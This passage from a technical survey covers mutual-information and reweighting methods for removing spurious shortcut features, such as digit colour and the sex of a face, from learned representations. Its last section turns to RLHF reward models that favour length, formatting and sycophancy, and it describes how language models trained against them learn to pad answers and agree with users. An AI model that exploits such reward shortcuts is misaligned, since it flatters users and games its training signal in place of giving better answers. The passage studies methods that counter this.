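Without a constraint, the estimate of s₁ is 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂. The second measurement, x₂, helps in training because it is correlated with s₁ and its noise is separate from that of x₁. At test time the correlation is gone, so x₂ only adds error.

The marginal constraint requires the parts to be uncorrelated, although the sources themselves have a correlation of 0.8. The best way to meet it is to subtract some of the other measurement from each, which gives 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ as the estimate of s₁. If the noise is zero and s₁ = 1, this estimate is 0.61 when s₂ = 1 and 1.53 when s₂ = −1. The model still depends on the shortcut, but with the opposite sign and more heavily than the unconstrained model did.

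Under the conditional constraint, z₁ can simply be x₁. Once s₁ is fixed, the only thing that still varies in x₁ is its own noise, which has nothing to do with x₂. If each part uses its own measurement, the two conditions can hold together only when neither part uses the other's. The model loses one percentage point in training compared with no constraint, because the correlation really was useful there, and it loses nothing when the correlation disappears. (The figure of 90.9 per cent fits a weight of 0.91 rather than exactly 1. Shrinking a noisy measurement slightly reduces its average error, and a weight of 1 would explain 90.0 per cent.)

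### Shuffling features within a class

Images have no such exact solution, so Funke and colleagues train an adversary on shuffled features. In the running example, the method would take all the high digits in a batch and randomly swap the colour parts of their representations. If the shape and colour parts are independent within the class, the shuffled combinations look like the originals. A discriminator learns to tell the two apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The method repeats this for every value of every attribute, so the computation grows with the total number of values, and it works only for discrete attributes. The marginal version shuffles the whole batch regardless of class.

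They first tested it on the task of naming two handwritten digits placed side by side. Each digit was a 3 or an 8, grey patches hid parts of both, and the two digits usually matched in the training data. Accuracy fell when the correlation changed at test time under both ordinary training and the marginal penalty, and was more consistent under the conditional penalty. When the digits were clearly visible, ordinary training already did well, since the network gained little by guessing one digit from the other.

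On CelebA, the two attributes were sex and smiling, with training correlations from 0 to 0.8. The conditional penalty helped most at medium and high correlations and did no harm at low ones. At 0.8, most of the men in the training set were smiling and most of the women were not. The table gives the percentage of incorrect predictions in each group at this correlation, with an equally weighted average added.

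| Training | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 | 22.8 |
| Marginal penalty | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 | 22.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 | 15.5 |

The marginal penalty hardly changed the average. It mostly moved errors from the rare combinations to the common ones, much as the three-output encoder did in the two-class calculation. The penalty would have looked successful if the model had been evaluated only on an inverted test set, but Funke and colleagues point out that the same model does poorly on data like its training data.

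They also measured how much information the two parts shared on faces where sex and smiling were unrelated. The score was 0.302 after ordinary training, 0.111 with the marginal penalty and 0.042 with the conditional one. The conditional penalty therefore brought the two parts closer to independence on balanced data than the marginal penalty did, even though the marginal penalty targets independence directly. The conditional penalty also stayed ahead when they cut the number of labels per attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513.

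Two balanced binary attributes with a correlation of 0.8 agree in 90% of examples. At 0.9, the strongest correlation in the digit experiment, they agree in 95%. Neither experiment came near the range where Li and colleagues found that debiasing methods stop helping.

### When the label comes last

The within-class condition suits coloured digits because the label comes before the image, and the shapes of 7s vary independently of their colour.

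The argument fails when the label comes last in the causal order, as when Veitch and colleagues consider predicting a review's "helpful" votes without relying on its sentiment. Suppose half of reviews are well written and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are cheerful and the others are gloomy. A review gets many votes if it is well written, about a book, or both.

A predictor that uses only the quality of the writing is marginally independent of sentiment, as it should be. But gloomy reviews get many votes only if they are well written, so among reviews with many votes, all of the gloomy ones are well written and only half of the cheerful ones are. This dependence gives I(Z;A|Y) = 0.19 bits. A conditional penalty would therefore penalise the right predictor, while a marginal penalty would not.

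Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on text. They measured dependence with maximum mean discrepancy, comparing texts with different attribute values either overall (the marginal penalty) or within each class (the conditional penalty). On synthetic data in which the label came first, they changed the attribute in each text and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The conditional penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent at best for the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty made predictions more stable, but accuracy became very low on data like the training data. A model that gives nearly every text the same label also has a low flip rate, so flip rate has to be judged together with accuracy.

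### When the attribute helps to read the label

Even where the within-class condition fits the causal order, enforcing it can discard useful information. Suppose the red ink in the coloured digits is so pale that shapes are hard to make out. A classifier that uses colour can give shape less weight in red images, but the penalty discourages this because the classifier's confidence then varies with colour within each class.

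*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this. The label is a coin toss, and the attribute has two equally likely values unrelated to the label. The input consists of the attribute and a clue, which matches the label 90 per cent of the time for one attribute value and is random for the other. The best predictor uses the attribute to determine whether the clue is informative, and it is right 70 per cent of the time overall.

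Puli and colleagues prove that every representation independent of the attribute does worse than this. In their example, Z has the same distribution for both labels where the clue is random. Independence within each class then requires Z to have that same distribution where the clue is informative, so Z carries no information about the label anywhere and accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

They propose a looser condition. In data where the attribute and label are unrelated, knowing the attribute should not improve a prediction of the label that already uses Z. A representation that includes the attribute can meet this condition. They prove that, if every attribute value can occur with every label, the resulting predictor does at least as well as one based on class frequencies alone, however the correlation changes.

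After reweighting the data, their training method penalises the dependence between the attribute and the pair (Z, Y). This is stricter than the condition in their theory, which they avoid because it can leave training stuck at a representation that does not predict the label. When Y and A are independent in the data, the penalty equals I(Z;A|Y), so it rules out the same useful features. This objection matters little for ordinary coloured digits, whose shapes are legible in every colour, but it would matter more if one hospital's scanner produced much noisier images than another's.

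### A simple model in place of attribute labels

The penalties so far need attribute labels, which many datasets lack. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, use the predictions of a deliberately simple model instead. Their method, CMID (conditional mutual information debiasing), has two stages:

1. Train a simple model Mₛ on the ordinary task.
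2. Train the main model M to minimise the task loss plus λ · I(M;Mₛ|Y), where M and Mₛ stand for the two models' predictions.

The assumption is that spurious attributes are easier to learn than core features, so the simple model will mostly pick up the shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues checked this on two datasets. On coloured digits, a linear model identified the colour perfectly but the digit with 86.6 per cent accuracy, while a larger network reached 96.7 per cent on the digit. On bird photographs, a shallow convolutional network recognised the background 78.4 per cent of the time and the type of bird 60.4 per cent. When they trained the linear model on the digit task, it scored 84.9 per cent in training and 10.7 per cent on a test set where colour matched the label only 10 per cent of the time.

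The penalty has to be conditional on the class because two good models will agree simply by being right. Within a class, agreement means that they make the same mistakes. Dependence between predictions is also much easier to estimate than dependence involving a full representation. With two classes, each prediction takes only two values, so the method counts how often each combination occurs in each class. A steep sigmoid replaces the hard threshold to give the penalty a usable gradient.

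On the bird photographs, a shallow convolutional network worked best as the simple model. A linear model could not recognise the background, and a deep network also learned something about the birds, so a penalty against its predictions discouraged use of the core feature too. Vasudeva and colleagues report better robustness or fairness across ten benchmark datasets, but little improvement in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where they found sex and hair colour about equally hard to learn.

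The penalty applies to predictions rather than features, so it is zero when the main model gets every training label right. The model's predictions are then constant within each class and cannot depend on anything else, even if the model used colour for the aligned images and memorised the rest. The penalty can therefore affect training only while the model still makes mistakes.

### No penalty at perfect correlation

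The dependence within classes can never exceed the variation in the attribute within classes:

I(Z;A|Y) ≤ H(A|Y)

At q = 1, every low digit is red and every high digit is green, so H(A|Y) = 0 and the penalty is zero for every representation, including one that copies the colour. Training with the penalty is then the same as ordinary training for any λ.

The marginal penalty, by contrast, still applies to any representation that determines the label. Li and colleagues' results at perfect correlation are consistent with this. Across the 23 CelebA labels, the adversary and CSAD did worse than ordinary training, while bias-contrastive learning, which had no partner examples to use, did about as well as ordinary training.

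The conditional penalty can also vanish when the attribute does not determine the label. If the task is to name all ten digits, and every low digit is red and every high digit green, each digit has only one colour, so I(Z;A|Y) = 0. Even when the attribute varies within a class, the penalty may not remove the shortcut. If low digits are red or orange and high digits are green or blue, the penalty discourages the encoder from separating red from orange, but not from separating warm colours from cool ones, which is the distinction that predicts the label.

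Puli and colleagues note a related obstacle. Methods that match representations of the same class across groups of data cannot do so if some groups contain only one label. In the running example at q = 1, the red images and the green images each have only one label.

Just below perfect correlation, the penalty exists but is hard to estimate. At q = 0.999, a training set of 10,000 images has ten conflicting ones, five in each class. With batches of 100 images, the size Funke and colleagues used, about 90 per cent of batches contain no conflicting image. In those batches, shuffling the colour parts within a class only swaps one green for another, so the discriminator learns nothing about the difference between red and green.

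In principle, a larger λ could make up for this. At q = 0.999, λ = 50 gives the core feature an advantage of 0.58 bits over the attribute, about as much as λ = 1 gives at q = 0.95. But λ also multiplies any error in the estimate. With λ = 50, an error of 0.02 nats, which MINE reached on features of real photographs, would become 1.4 bits. No λ can exclude memorisation either. If an encoder uses colour for 9,990 images and memorises the class of the other ten, its output on the training data can be identical to the ideal classifier's, with a penalty of zero.

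### Requiring both kinds of independence

The fairness result on two-class scores suggests that adding a marginal penalty to a conditional one does not combine their strengths. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves for features in general that exact marginal and conditional independence together remove all predictive signal whenever the base rates differ.

In the running example at q = 0.95, high digits make up 95 per cent of green images and 5 per cent of red ones. Let P_high and P_low be the distributions of Z among high and low digits. Independence within each class means that these are the same for both colours, so

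- among green images, Z has the distribution 0.95 P_high + 0.05 P_low;
- among red images, it has the distribution 0.05 P_high + 0.95 P_low.

The difference between the two is 0.9 (P_high − P_low). Marginal independence requires this difference to be zero, so P_high = P_low and Z has the same distribution for both classes. This holds for any representation, including one that uses the colour.

The theorem assumes that both base rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes perfect correlation. Under perfect correlation, the conditional requirement is always met, and marginal independence alone removes the signal.

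Matsui Smola and Smola also work out what happens when the two conditions hold only approximately. They represent each distribution as a vector, so that the distance between two distributions has a length, and derive

signal ≤ (overall gap + within-class gap) / difference in base rates

For a classifier that outputs "high" or "low", these quantities are all differences in the rate of "high" outputs. The signal is the rate for high digits minus the rate for low digits, measured within one colour. The overall gap is the difference in rate between green and red images. The within-class gap is the larger of the two differences found by comparing the colours within each class. The table gives the values at q = 0.95, where the base rates differ by 0.9.

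| Classifier | Overall gap | Within-class gap | Signal in green images | Signal in red images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal for a random tenth of images, otherwise "low" | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three-output encoder, "undecided" counted as "high" | 0 | 0.947 | 1 | 0.053 |
| Colour only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three-output encoder has a large within-class gap because it outputs "high" for 95 per cent of the red low digits and for none of the green ones.

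The ideal classifier meets the bound exactly, and so does the version that works for only a tenth of the images. Matsui Smola and Smola use the same construction to show that the bound is the best possible. They start from features that are independent of the group within each class, then replace the features of a random share of people with a constant. The overall gap and the signal shrink in proportion, so the trade-off is a straight line. The line ends at the largest signal that features can carry without depending on the group within a class.

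They compared this frontier with three existing kinds of encoder on three datasets, where the base rates differed by 0.199 (Adult), 0.132 (COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending) and 0.086 (Californian census data). No result can lie above the frontier, because it is an algebraic bound. Most results lay well below it, so the encoders lost more signal than their level of independence required.

A linear program that chose random decision thresholds separately for each group followed the line to its end. However, it requires each person's group at prediction time, which a shortcut-free image classifier usually would not have.

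The accuracy lost by enforcing marginal independence depends on how much the label's base rate differs between groups. In CelebA, about 24 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men have blond hair, so a perfect classifier's rate of blond predictions would differ between the sexes by only 22 percentage points.

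## Changing the data by rebalancing or adding samples

The marginal penalty conflicts with the label only because the attribute and label are correlated in the data used to measure I(Z;A) during training. Weighting the data can remove that correlation. In the running example at q = 0.99, 10,000 training images include 9,900 aligned images and 100 conflicting ones. Makar and colleagues use the weights P(y)P(a)/P(y,a), which give each aligned image a weight of 0.25/0.495, about 0.505, and each conflicting image a weight of 0.25/0.005 = 50. Each group then has a total weight of 5,000, so colour and class are independent in the weighted data and H(Y|A) rises from 0.081 bits to 1 bit.

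The table shows what this does to the penalised objective, in bits.

| Representation | Weighted task loss | Weighted penalty | Weighted total | Total without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature (Z = Y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.919λ |
| Attribute (Z = A) | 1 | λ | 1 + λ | 0.081 + λ |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the weighted data, the core feature has no marginal penalty and is the best of the three at any λ, so a large λ no longer makes the constant representation preferable.

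### What the penalty adds to the weights

Even when λ = 0, the weighted task loss favours the core feature over colour by a full bit. Makar and colleagues still use a penalty because the weights make training depend heavily on a few images. Their objective combines a weighted classification loss with a weighted penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy between the representations of the two attribute groups. They show that the penalty is biased without the weights, and that weighting alone gives a high-variance result.

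Memorisation is one way the weights can fail. An encoder that records the colour of every image and also memorises the 100 exceptions can fit every label, so it has the same weighted task loss as an encoder that recognises shape. Its penalty exceeds the core feature's by only 0.081λ bits without weights, compared with λ bits with them. But an encoder that memorises the exceptions and outputs only the label has the same penalty as the core feature, with or without weights.

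Puli and colleagues describe another failure, which can occur even with unlimited data. Suppose one measurement equals the label plus the attribute plus noise. In balanced data, this measurement rises with the label, so a classifier learns to use it. In a population where the attribute tends to be minus twice the label, the measurement falls as the label rises, and a classifier that uses it can do worse than one that ignores the input. If another measurement equals the label minus the attribute, adding the two cancels the attribute. Balancing the data does not by itself make the classifier use this sum, but penalising dependence between Z and A in the balanced data favours the sum.

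Puli and colleagues use equivalent weights, P(y)/P(y|a), and estimate P(y|a) with a network, so the attribute can be as complex as the border of an image. They trained on data with a 90 per cent correlation and tested with the correlation reversed. Accuracy on bird photographs rose from 66 to 83 per cent, compared with 90 for a network trained on balanced data. On chest radiographs for pneumonia, it rose from 37 to 61 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

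### The cost in effective sample size

Weights change how much each conflicting image counts, but they do not add any. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted images whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average. At q = 0.99, the weights sum to 10,000. Their squares sum to 9,900 × 0.505² + 100 × 50², or about 252,500, nearly all of it from the 100 conflicting images. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 252,500, or about 396.

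For N images, the general formula is 4Nq(1 − q), which is about four times the number of conflicting images when q is near 1.

| Agreement rate q | Conflicting images per 10,000 | Weight of an aligned image | Weight of a conflicting image | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.556 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.526 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.505 | 50 | 396 |
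| 0.999 | 10 | 0.5005 | 500 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | none needed | undefined | no balanced weighting exists |

More data of the same kind helps as long as q is below 1. A million images at q = 0.999 have an effective sample size of about 4,000, although H(Y|A) is the same as for 10,000 images at that q. Oversampling repeats the same 100 images instead of multiplying their loss, so it has the same limit as weighting.

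At q = 1, the formula for the weights divides by zero, and no other weights can help. Every red image is a low digit and every green image is a high digit, so H(Y|A) stays at zero under any weighting.

When the correlation is almost perfect, one compromise is to cap the largest weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does this to keep training from concentrating on a few examples. In the running example at q = 0.99, capping the weight of conflicting images at 20 instead of 50 nearly triples the effective sample size, from 396 to 1,152. Colour and class then agree in 71 per cent of the weighted data, and H(Y|A) is 0.86 bits. The penalty on the core feature falls from 0.919λ bits before weighting to 0.14λ bits, so even this fairly tight cap keeps most of the benefit of reweighting.

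### Weights without attribute labels

The weights so far require the attribute of every training image. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, replace it with the features of a deliberately biased network. Their goal is to maximise H(Y|A), or equivalently to minimise I(Y;A) − H(Y), by choosing weights. The method, CCDB, has three stages:

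1. Train a network on part of the training data, typically 30 to 50 per cent, with an added term that pulls images of the same class together. A smaller training set makes its features depend more on the shortcut.
2. Compute these features for all the images. Within each class, choose weights that bring the features' mean and covariance as close as possible to those of the whole dataset.
3. Train a new network on images drawn according to the weights.

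In the running example, if the biased features record only colour, stage 2 splits the weight in each class equally between red and green images. These weights equal those of Makar and colleagues up to scale. CCDB lowers the information between attribute and label in the data, I(Y;A), and does not penalize the final network's I(Z;A).

Zhao and colleagues also limit the logarithm of each weight before normalisation, usually to between −2 and 2, so the largest weight in a class can be at most e⁴ (about 55) times the smallest. Balancing the running example at q = 0.99 would need a ratio of 99, which is more than this limit allows. They found that a looser limit of about 2.5 worked better on strongly correlated data, and a tighter one of about 1.5 worked better on bird photographs.

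*Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) describes a later version, FG-CCDB, which predicts a discrete attribute for each image and gives the same weight to all images with the same label and predicted attribute. The table shows percentage accuracy on unbiased test sets for ten-class digits with colour shortcuts and ten-class photographs with corruption shortcuts.

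| Method | Digits, 0.5% conflicting | Digits, 5% conflicting | Photographs, 0.5% conflicting | Photographs, 5% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.2 | 82.2 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| LfF | 52.5 | 80.6 | 28.6 | 50.3 |
| Group DRO (uses attribute labels) | 63.1 | 84.2 | 33.4 | 57.3 |
| CCDB | 83.2 | 96.4 | 55.1 | 74.6 |
| FG-CCDB | 89.0 | 98.2 | 55.3 | 78.1 |

On the digits, both methods improve most over ordinary training when conflicting samples are rarest, and they can still produce a good classifier when those samples make up only 0.5 per cent of the data. On the photographs, the improvements are somewhat larger at 5 per cent than at 0.5 per cent.

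However, FG-CCDB's published formula overcorrects. Weighting each image by P(a)/P(a|y) would make attribute and label independent, but the formula also divides this factor by the number of images with the same attribute and label. In the running example at q = 0.99, this gives conflicting images 99 per cent of the total weight instead of half. Colour and class then agree in only 1 per cent of the weighted data, so I(Y;A) is again 0.919 bits, with the correlation reversed.

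With ten classes, the same excess does much less harm. If conflicting colours are evenly spread and nearly all the weight is on conflicting images, a colour only rules out one of the ten digits, which gives 0.15 bits of information about the digit. This may help explain why the method does so well on ten-class data. Zhao and Zhang report weight ratios of up to 1,000, compared with 100 for ordinary group balancing. They argue that equal total weights are not enough because the common combinations contain more varied images.

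### Generating the missing samples

A generator can add new images, whereas weighting only reuses existing ones. Puli and colleagues tested a version of their method that learns to generate an image from a label and an attribute, then creates new images from labels and attributes drawn independently of each other. Its accuracy was 68 per cent on coloured digits, compared with 75 for weighting, and 41 per cent on the pneumonia radiographs, compared with 61. On the bird photographs, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the generator had only about 3,500 training images.

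*SAGE* (2026) uses a newer image generator and needs no attribute labels. It finds clusters within each class, generates more images for the rare ones, and retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced synthetic set. A rare cluster may reflect pose or lighting instead of the shortcut, so some of the new images may not help.

At perfect correlation, the biased data contain no red high digits. A generator trained on that data alone can produce one only if it has learned to vary colour and shape separately, and nothing in the training images requires it to do so. The generators that Li and colleagues tested on perfectly correlated CelebA images had this problem and brought no improvement.

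### An image filter trained on outside data

In *SABAF*, Li and colleagues propose adding other data in which the attribute and label are not perfectly correlated. These data need attribute labels but no target labels. One collection of faces labelled by sex could therefore be used for many tasks, such as predicting hair colour or detecting glasses.

Their method trains a filter that turns each image into a similar image without the attribute. An encoder computes features z from the image x, and a decoder turns z and an attribute value back into an image. Given the true attribute a, the decoder should reproduce the original. Given a neutral value a′, it produces the filtered image. For coloured digits, a′ is one fixed colour, and for faces it is an equal probability of both sexes. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

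- **Mutual information.** MINE estimates the information between z and the attribute, and the encoder learns to lower it.
- **Attribute prediction.** A separate network should find the true attribute in the reconstruction and the neutral value in the filtered image.
- **Reconstruction.** The reconstruction should match the original pixel by pixel, measured by the average absolute difference.
- **Realism.** A critic network compares filtered images with originals, and the filter learns to make their distributions similar.

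After training, Li and colleagues freeze the filter, apply it to the biased training set and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

If every woman in the data is blond and no man is, the decoder can infer hair colour from the attribute value. The encoder can then lower the mutual information without worsening the reconstruction by leaving hair colour out of z, and the filtered image loses it too. In the outside data, women have hair of many colours, so the attribute value is not enough to reconstruct the image well and z has to include hair colour.

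The results below are percentages at perfect correlation. For CelebA, the outside data were either synthetic faces or FFHQ, another collection of face photographs. For the Adult census records, the outside data were the original balanced training set without its income labels.

| Training | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
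| Filter without outside data | 66.3 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 0.6 |
| Filter with FFHQ | 71.5 | 47.2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Filter with synthetic faces | 71.4 | 48.1 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Filter with original records | not applicable | not applicable | 74.9 | 57.6 |

The filter did no better than ordinary training without outside data. Adding that data raised accuracy substantially on both datasets, especially Adult. But the Adult test was unusually favourable, because its outside data came from the same source as the training data and had no correlation between sex and income.

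The networks still relied on sex. On CelebA, accuracy on conflicting photographs remained below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on aligned ones was about 96 per cent. Ordinary training on the original CelebA images, which include labelled conflicting samples, reached 75.9 per cent on the balanced set and 52.5 per cent on conflicting photographs, so real conflicting samples with labels helped more than the filter and its outside data. Adding the filter, trained only on those original images, raised the two figures to 89.8 and 85.3 per cent.

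Li and colleagues also tested how much of the attribute the filter leaves in place by training a new classifier to predict sex from filtered images. It was 84.7 per cent accurate, compared with 98.3 per cent on unfiltered images. With no weight on the reconstruction loss, accuracy in predicting sex fell to 70.9 per cent, but average accuracy on 23 other facial attributes also fell, from 81.6 to 43.8 per cent.

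The outside data may account for more of the filter's performance than its design does. Li and colleagues also used an ordinary classifier, trained on the perfectly correlated photographs, to predict hair colour for the FFHQ images. They then trained the other debiasing methods on both the original photographs and the FFHQ images. Domain-independent training reached 70.6 per cent on the balanced set and 46.9 per cent on conflicting photographs, nearly as good as the filter with FFHQ.

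The results of the same experiment on Adult are harder to explain. The classifier that supplied the income labels was right on only about 1 per cent of conflicting test records, so it should have labelled nearly all the added records according to sex. Training on them should then have reinforced the shortcut. Yet accuracy rose from 50.6 to 60.9 per cent with ordinary training, and reached 73.8 per cent with bias-contrastive learning.

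### What the necessary condition rules out

Li and colleagues treat the outside data as one case of a general requirement. They define a "Universal distribution" as a joint distribution of images, labels and attributes in which each of the three has the same distribution as in the training data, but H(Y|A) is above zero. They claim that such a distribution must exist for a method to both remove the attribute completely and achieve the best performance.

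The proof uses the bound on label information to show that removing information about the attribute also removes information about the label when both are measured on perfectly correlated data. This remains true even if another distribution exists, because the quantities in the bound still come from the training data.

The condition is also too weak to exclude any real task. Assigning each training image a random label and a random colour value, while keeping the overall proportions the same, produces a distribution that satisfies every part of the definition. H(Y|A) then equals H(Y), which is above zero whenever there is more than one class. A Universal distribution therefore exists for any classification task, even if nobody could learn anything from it. The definition omits the key requirement that images relate to labels and attributes as they do in the world.

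Prior knowledge of how the attribute affects the image can take the place of outside data. Someone who knows that colour is irrelevant can convert perfectly correlated digits to greyscale and train an ordinary classifier on shape. The classifier would work on digits in random colours, although its representation would have I(Z;A) = 1 bit on the training data. Training requires some information that separates the attribute from the core feature, and either outside data or prior knowledge can provide it.

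The experiments support a more practical condition. On digits perfectly correlated with their colour, the filter beat ordinary training as long as that correlation was moderately weaker in the outside data. Li and colleagues list this sensitivity to the outside data as a limitation.

### When more data cannot identify the core feature

Outside data can also help when nobody has labelled the attribute, if the data come from several environments. An environment is a dataset with its own correlations, such as the images from one hospital. Suppose the labels in the running example are noisy, so that shape predicts them only 75 per cent of the time. If colour predicts them 95 per cent of the time in one environment and 80 per cent in another, the change shows that colour is unreliable. If colour predicts them 95 per cent of the time in both, it looks as stable as shape and more accurate.

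In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem in a linear model with normally distributed variables. The label is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. Each spurious feature is the label multiplied by a number that depends on the environment, plus noise. If those numbers are the same in every environment, the environments have identical distributions, so any given set of features predicts the label equally well in all of them. No amount of data can then identify the core features by their stability.

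Zhou and colleagues prove that if the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, the core features can be identified, except in special cases where effects cancel. With 20 features, four of them core, covering every spurious direction requires at least 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more structured way, and the paper's simulations with these dimensions used four environments.

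Under further assumptions, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious relation differs between environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required, and a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. In one simulation, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly identified from 20 to 100 per cent. In another, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased that share from 70 to 100 per cent.

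Even when the core features are identifiable in principle, there may be no practical algorithm for finding them. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments and a single core direction. An exhaustive search can find this direction with a number of samples polynomial in the problem size, but it takes exponential time. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the direction, even approximately, unless a computational hardness assumption is false.

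Under that assumption, a hidden direction involving only a few of the features determines how the features predict the label. Samples can be generated efficiently without knowing the direction, and an exhaustive search can recognise it given enough samples, but finding it is as hard as another problem that no efficient algorithm can solve on typical inputs. The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, in which the task is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows directly from existing results on that problem.

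The construction takes a prediction problem that is assumed to be hard and adds one spurious feature, whose relation to the label differs between environments. Comparing environments easily reveals this feature. Finding the core direction is hard, and would be even without the spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that data from varied environments do not always make learning efficient, but it does not show that removing a shortcut is the hard part. It also concerns worst-case problems, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that datasets such as coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds have enough structure for efficient methods to work.

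## Penalising length and style in reward models

A classifier can ignore a digit's colour without losing useful information, because colour has nothing to do with which digit it is. But an answer may be long because it explains more or because it is padded, and only padding is a reason to distrust length.

Shortcut features matter for reward models, which developers use to train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give every answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned that people usually prefer longer answers, the language model learns to write longer ones. Bold text,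 lists and agreement with the user (sycophancy) can become shortcuts in the same way. Most of these attributes are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

### How well length predicts the preferred answer

*ODIN* (2024) reports that people preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of pairs in the test set of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by people. Let the label Y be which answer people preferred and the attribute A be which is longer. If the answers within each pair are in random order, this is the two-class example with q = 0.66, so H(Y|A) is 0.925 bits and length provides only 0.075 bits of information about the preference.

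The correlation is therefore far from perfect. A representation with no information about which answer is longer could still carry up to 0.68 bits about the preference, and its predictions could match people's choices in up to 84 per cent of pairs. The reward models in *ODIN* reach about 70 per cent, well below this limit.

The effect of a length penalty on accuracy depends on why people prefer longer answers. Suppose longer answers really are better in 66 per cent of pairs. A reward model that judged quality perfectly would choose the longer answer 66 per cent of the time, and a marginal penalty strong enough to bring this down to 50 per cent would make the model wrong in at least 16 per cent of pairs. Now suppose longer answers are better only half the time, and people choose them more often because length impresses them. The same penalty would not make the model worse at judging quality,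 although the model would agree with people's choices less often.

Both cases produce the same 66 per cent, so H(Y|A) cannot distinguish them. Accuracy on further human preferences cannot either, because it falls in both cases. Telling them apart requires other evidence about quality, such as whether the answers are correct.

### Two methods from 2024

*ODIN* gives the reward model two output heads, one for quality and one for length, that share the same features. The two heads are trained so that the sum of their scores predicts people's choices. An added loss pushes the length head's score towards a high correlation with the number of tokens in the response, and the quality head's score towards zero correlation with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. The language model then trains on the quality head alone. *ODIN* uses the Pearson correlation within each batch, which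 measures only linear dependence.

The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. Accuracy fell from 86.8 to 82.4 per cent when the preferred answer was the longer one, but rose from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent when it was the shorter one. In a small study, human raters also preferred answers from language models trained with this method to answers of similar length from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

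These accuracies imply that the quality head still scored the longer answer higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model, while people preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent. The correlation between reward and length could still be near zero because it was calculated across answers to different prompts. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training.

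Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, do not name an attribute at all. They maximise

I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z|Y)

where X is the prompt and answer, and β sets how strongly training compresses the representation Z. In practice, the encoder outputs a normal distribution for each answer, and the loss charges for its KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. This charge is an upper bound on the information Z retains about X.

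In a test of helpfulness, GPT-4, as judge, preferred the resulting language model's answers in 54.5 per cent of comparisons with a model trained using ordinary reward modelling, and preferred the other model's answers in 12.0 per cent. The resulting model's answers were also shorter on most of the datasets tested. Miao and colleagues explain that detail is relevant to human preference but mere length is not. The compression term does not distinguish between the two, though. Length takes few bits to store, like the white patch on MNIST's even digits, so a compressed representation can easily keep it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) continues this work with the same kind of objective.

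### A mutual information penalty on relative length

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIR, the reward-model method most similar to the image methods, to reduce bias from length, sycophancy and formatting. Its objective is the usual preference loss plus λ times a CLUB estimate of the mutual information between the reward model's features and the attribute. Predicting an exact token count from the features is difficult, so the attribute for length is whether the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one. A small network predicts this from the difference between the two answers' features.

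Li, Cheng and colleagues derive the method as a marginal penalty, but their algorithm always puts the preferred answer first. The label is then the same for every pair, so the penalty is in effect conditional, measuring only the dependence between features and length that remains once the preference is known. A reward model that always scores the preferred answer higher by the same margin incurs no penalty, however often people prefer longer answers.

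This avoids the conflict with the label but can still penalise useful length. If extra detail makes an answer better, the margin should be larger on average when the preferred answer is the longer one, and the penalty discourages that difference.

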